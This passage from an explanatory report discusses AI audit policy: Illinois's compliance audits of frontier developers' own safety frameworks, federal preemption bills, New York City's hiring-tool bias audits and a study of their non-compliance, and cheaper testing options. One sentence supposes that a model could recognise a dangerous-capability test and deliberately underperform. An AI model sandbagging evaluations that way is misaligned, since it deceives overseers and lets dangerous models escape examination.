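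If the companies keep to those dates, they will have hired auditors a year before Illinois requires it, which would be useful practice. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Unless it does, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment but no fine.

Embedded evaluators may find out more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they can watch staff make decisions. How much they can tell the public depends on the terms of their agreement, and OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than those Anthropic gave METR. Neither company has to offer another agreement when the current one ends, so the public could learn nothing about the following year even if the evaluator's access had been excellent.

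Congress could replace or weaken the state laws before the Illinois audits begin. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that her Republican co-sponsor had not accepted the changes.

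At the panel that Keith covered that day, neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that even if Congress acts, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule requires audits at least as strict. That condition binds Illinois officials but not Congress, which could still override the entire state law.

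### Checking a company against its own promises

An Illinois auditor can give a good report to a company with a poor safety framework. The company writes the framework itself, and it must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets risk thresholds, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. The auditor checks that the framework covers them all and that the company followed it. The Illinois Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, which tests the company must run, or how well its safeguards must work.

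The best argument for starting with a modest requirement is that experts don't agree on what a good safety plan would contain. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights supports the Illinois law partly because it requires something modest that an auditor can do. There is a clear answer to whether a company ran a test before releasing a model, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether it was the right test. If a state wrote today's best guess into law, it might make companies keep running a test after researchers had found it useless.

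TechNet, a group that represents technology executives, objected even to this limited audit. It said Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The objection would be stronger if the audit assessed whether the framework was adequate. An auditor who checks compliance can use the company's own framework as the standard, but still has to judge which deviations are material.

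TechNet's other concern, about who will perform the audits, is stronger. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, told colleagues that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. This shortage matters less for compliance audits than it would for technical ones, because accountants already know how to compare records with written procedures and could hire a few specialists for the rest.

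A compliance audit also helps hold a company to its promises. Without one, a company can publish an impressive framework and ignore it, and outsiders would struggle to find out. In Illinois, failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

If auditors check a company against its own promises, the company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. Suppose company A promises to test all 20 of its models before internal use and tests 19. Company B promises to test models "where appropriate" and tests five. A's auditor may report a violation, while B's auditor has nothing to report. A reader who compared the two audits would conclude that B was safer.

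Some frameworks already resemble B's. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a company's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody could violate. A developer could instead promise a lot and break the promise when it becomes inconvenient, and the fines do little to discourage this. If a delayed release costs a developer $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is less than the cost of five hours of delay. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, but only if the published report shows clearly what happened.

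Two other rules in the Illinois Act make it harder for companies to promise little. A company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the largest developers already publish frameworks under California law, critics can compare versions and see what a company has removed. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claims that its safeguards reliably stop people from using a model to make weapons, an auditor has grounds to ask for the evidence, which comes close to asking whether the safeguards are adequate. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company can avoid the question by not making the claim.

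Auditors could expose vague promises with little extra work by counting them. For example, a framework might contain 60 commitments, of which only 35 are specific enough to test. The public would learn much more from "The company kept all 35 testable commitments, and 25 were too vague to test" than from "the company substantially complied". The Act already requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so they could include such a count without a change in the law. The state agency could encourage this in the non-binding guidance that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends.

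Starting with compliance therefore seems reasonable, as long as states don't treat a good report as evidence that a model is safe. Legislators could also use the count to see which subjects companies avoid making commitments on, since a minimum standard would be most useful there.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, an employer has been allowed to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.

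The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it may be breaking anti-discrimination laws. Like the Illinois audit, this one relies on somebody else to act on the result.

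Few employers published audit summaries or the notices that the law requires them to give applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices.

Yet the students couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer without a covered tool doesn't have to post an audit, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. A company can argue, for example, that its software only advises a recruiter and doesn't substantially assist the decision. The share of employers violating the law could be anywhere from zero, if only the 18 that posted audits used covered tools, to about 95%, if all 391 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit isn't evidence of either compliance or violation.

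An employer can have a financial reason to stay silent. Suppose that posting a poor ratio raises the chance of a $1 million discrimination claim by one percentage point, an expected cost of $10,000. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, but later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and every day of use counts separately, so a year of violations could cost nearly $550,000. Posting the audit would be cheaper for the employer if the chance of full enforcement were above about 2%. The law can therefore work even if enforcement is rare, but the city first has to find out which employers use the tools.

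Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Its thresholds are numerical, which leaves less room for argument than "substantially assist". But a private company might not publish its revenue, and the Transparency Index found that developers disclose little about the computing power they use for training. If a well-known developer is missing from the list, the public won't necessarily know whether it is breaking the law or is below a threshold. Officials could ask the company, and they should publish the answer where they can.

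### Who escapes examination

Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies a cost they can't afford, but the Illinois threshold is higher than that purpose requires. Even for a company with a tenth of the threshold revenue, a $300,000 audit would cost 0.6% of revenue. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could afford an audit, but the Act doesn't require one.

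The audit duty also takes effect late for fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue rises from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028, it qualifies as a large developer in 2029 and has 90 days before the audit duty begins. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. They don't have to publish a safety framework or summaries of their risk assessments.

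The threshold for computing power can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations may eventually match one that needed 10²⁶ when legislators set the threshold. A cheap test of dangerous abilities could find such models. If 20 developers each paid $30,000 for a short test, and the five with worrying results each paid $300,000 for an audit, the total would be $2.1 million, compared with $6 million for auditing all 20. This works only if the short test rarely misses a dangerous model, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

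No threshold for developers will help with most of the unchecked outputs described earlier. A hospital that relies on a faulty diagnosis tool, or a law firm that cites invented cases, isn't a frontier developer, and such errors will rarely harm close to 50 people or cause close to $1 billion in damage. Illinois, California and New York have focused on rare disasters caused by a few companies. That may be sensible when auditors are scarce, but people who hear that the state now audits AI could easily assume that it examines the system their doctor uses.

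Shared public testing can cut costs without exempting anyone. If three states each required a separate $300,000 audit from ten developers, the total would be $9 million. If all three accepted the same audit of each developer, it would be $3 million. California's SB 813 directs the state agency to let companies reuse reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, and Illinois can accept a sufficiently strict federal scheme.

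A federal laboratory could test each new model once on behalf of everybody. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. It gives reviewers 30 days, compared with 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The shorter period costs developers less in delayed sales but leaves less time to investigate strange results. If a single laboratory overlooks a fault, so will every state and customer that relies on its result, so some of the money saved by sharing one test would be well spent on a second team that uses different methods.

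Access for independent researchers is even cheaper. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students were able to survey more employers than a small inspection team could have visited because the information was public. But they could see only websites, not the software behind them. Similarly, researchers who study AI models can query a public chatbot but can't examine a model that only the company's staff use, and neither SB 315 nor SB 813 gives them a right to.

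A developer could give 100 research groups $10,000 each in free use of its public model for $1 million, about the estimated price of one moderately deep audit. The groups would probably find a wider variety of faults in the model than a single auditor, because they would have different expertise and questions. They could also publish without the developer's approval if the terms of access allowed it. To learn about internal models and the records of release decisions, the public would still depend on people who have the company's permission or a legal right to examine them.
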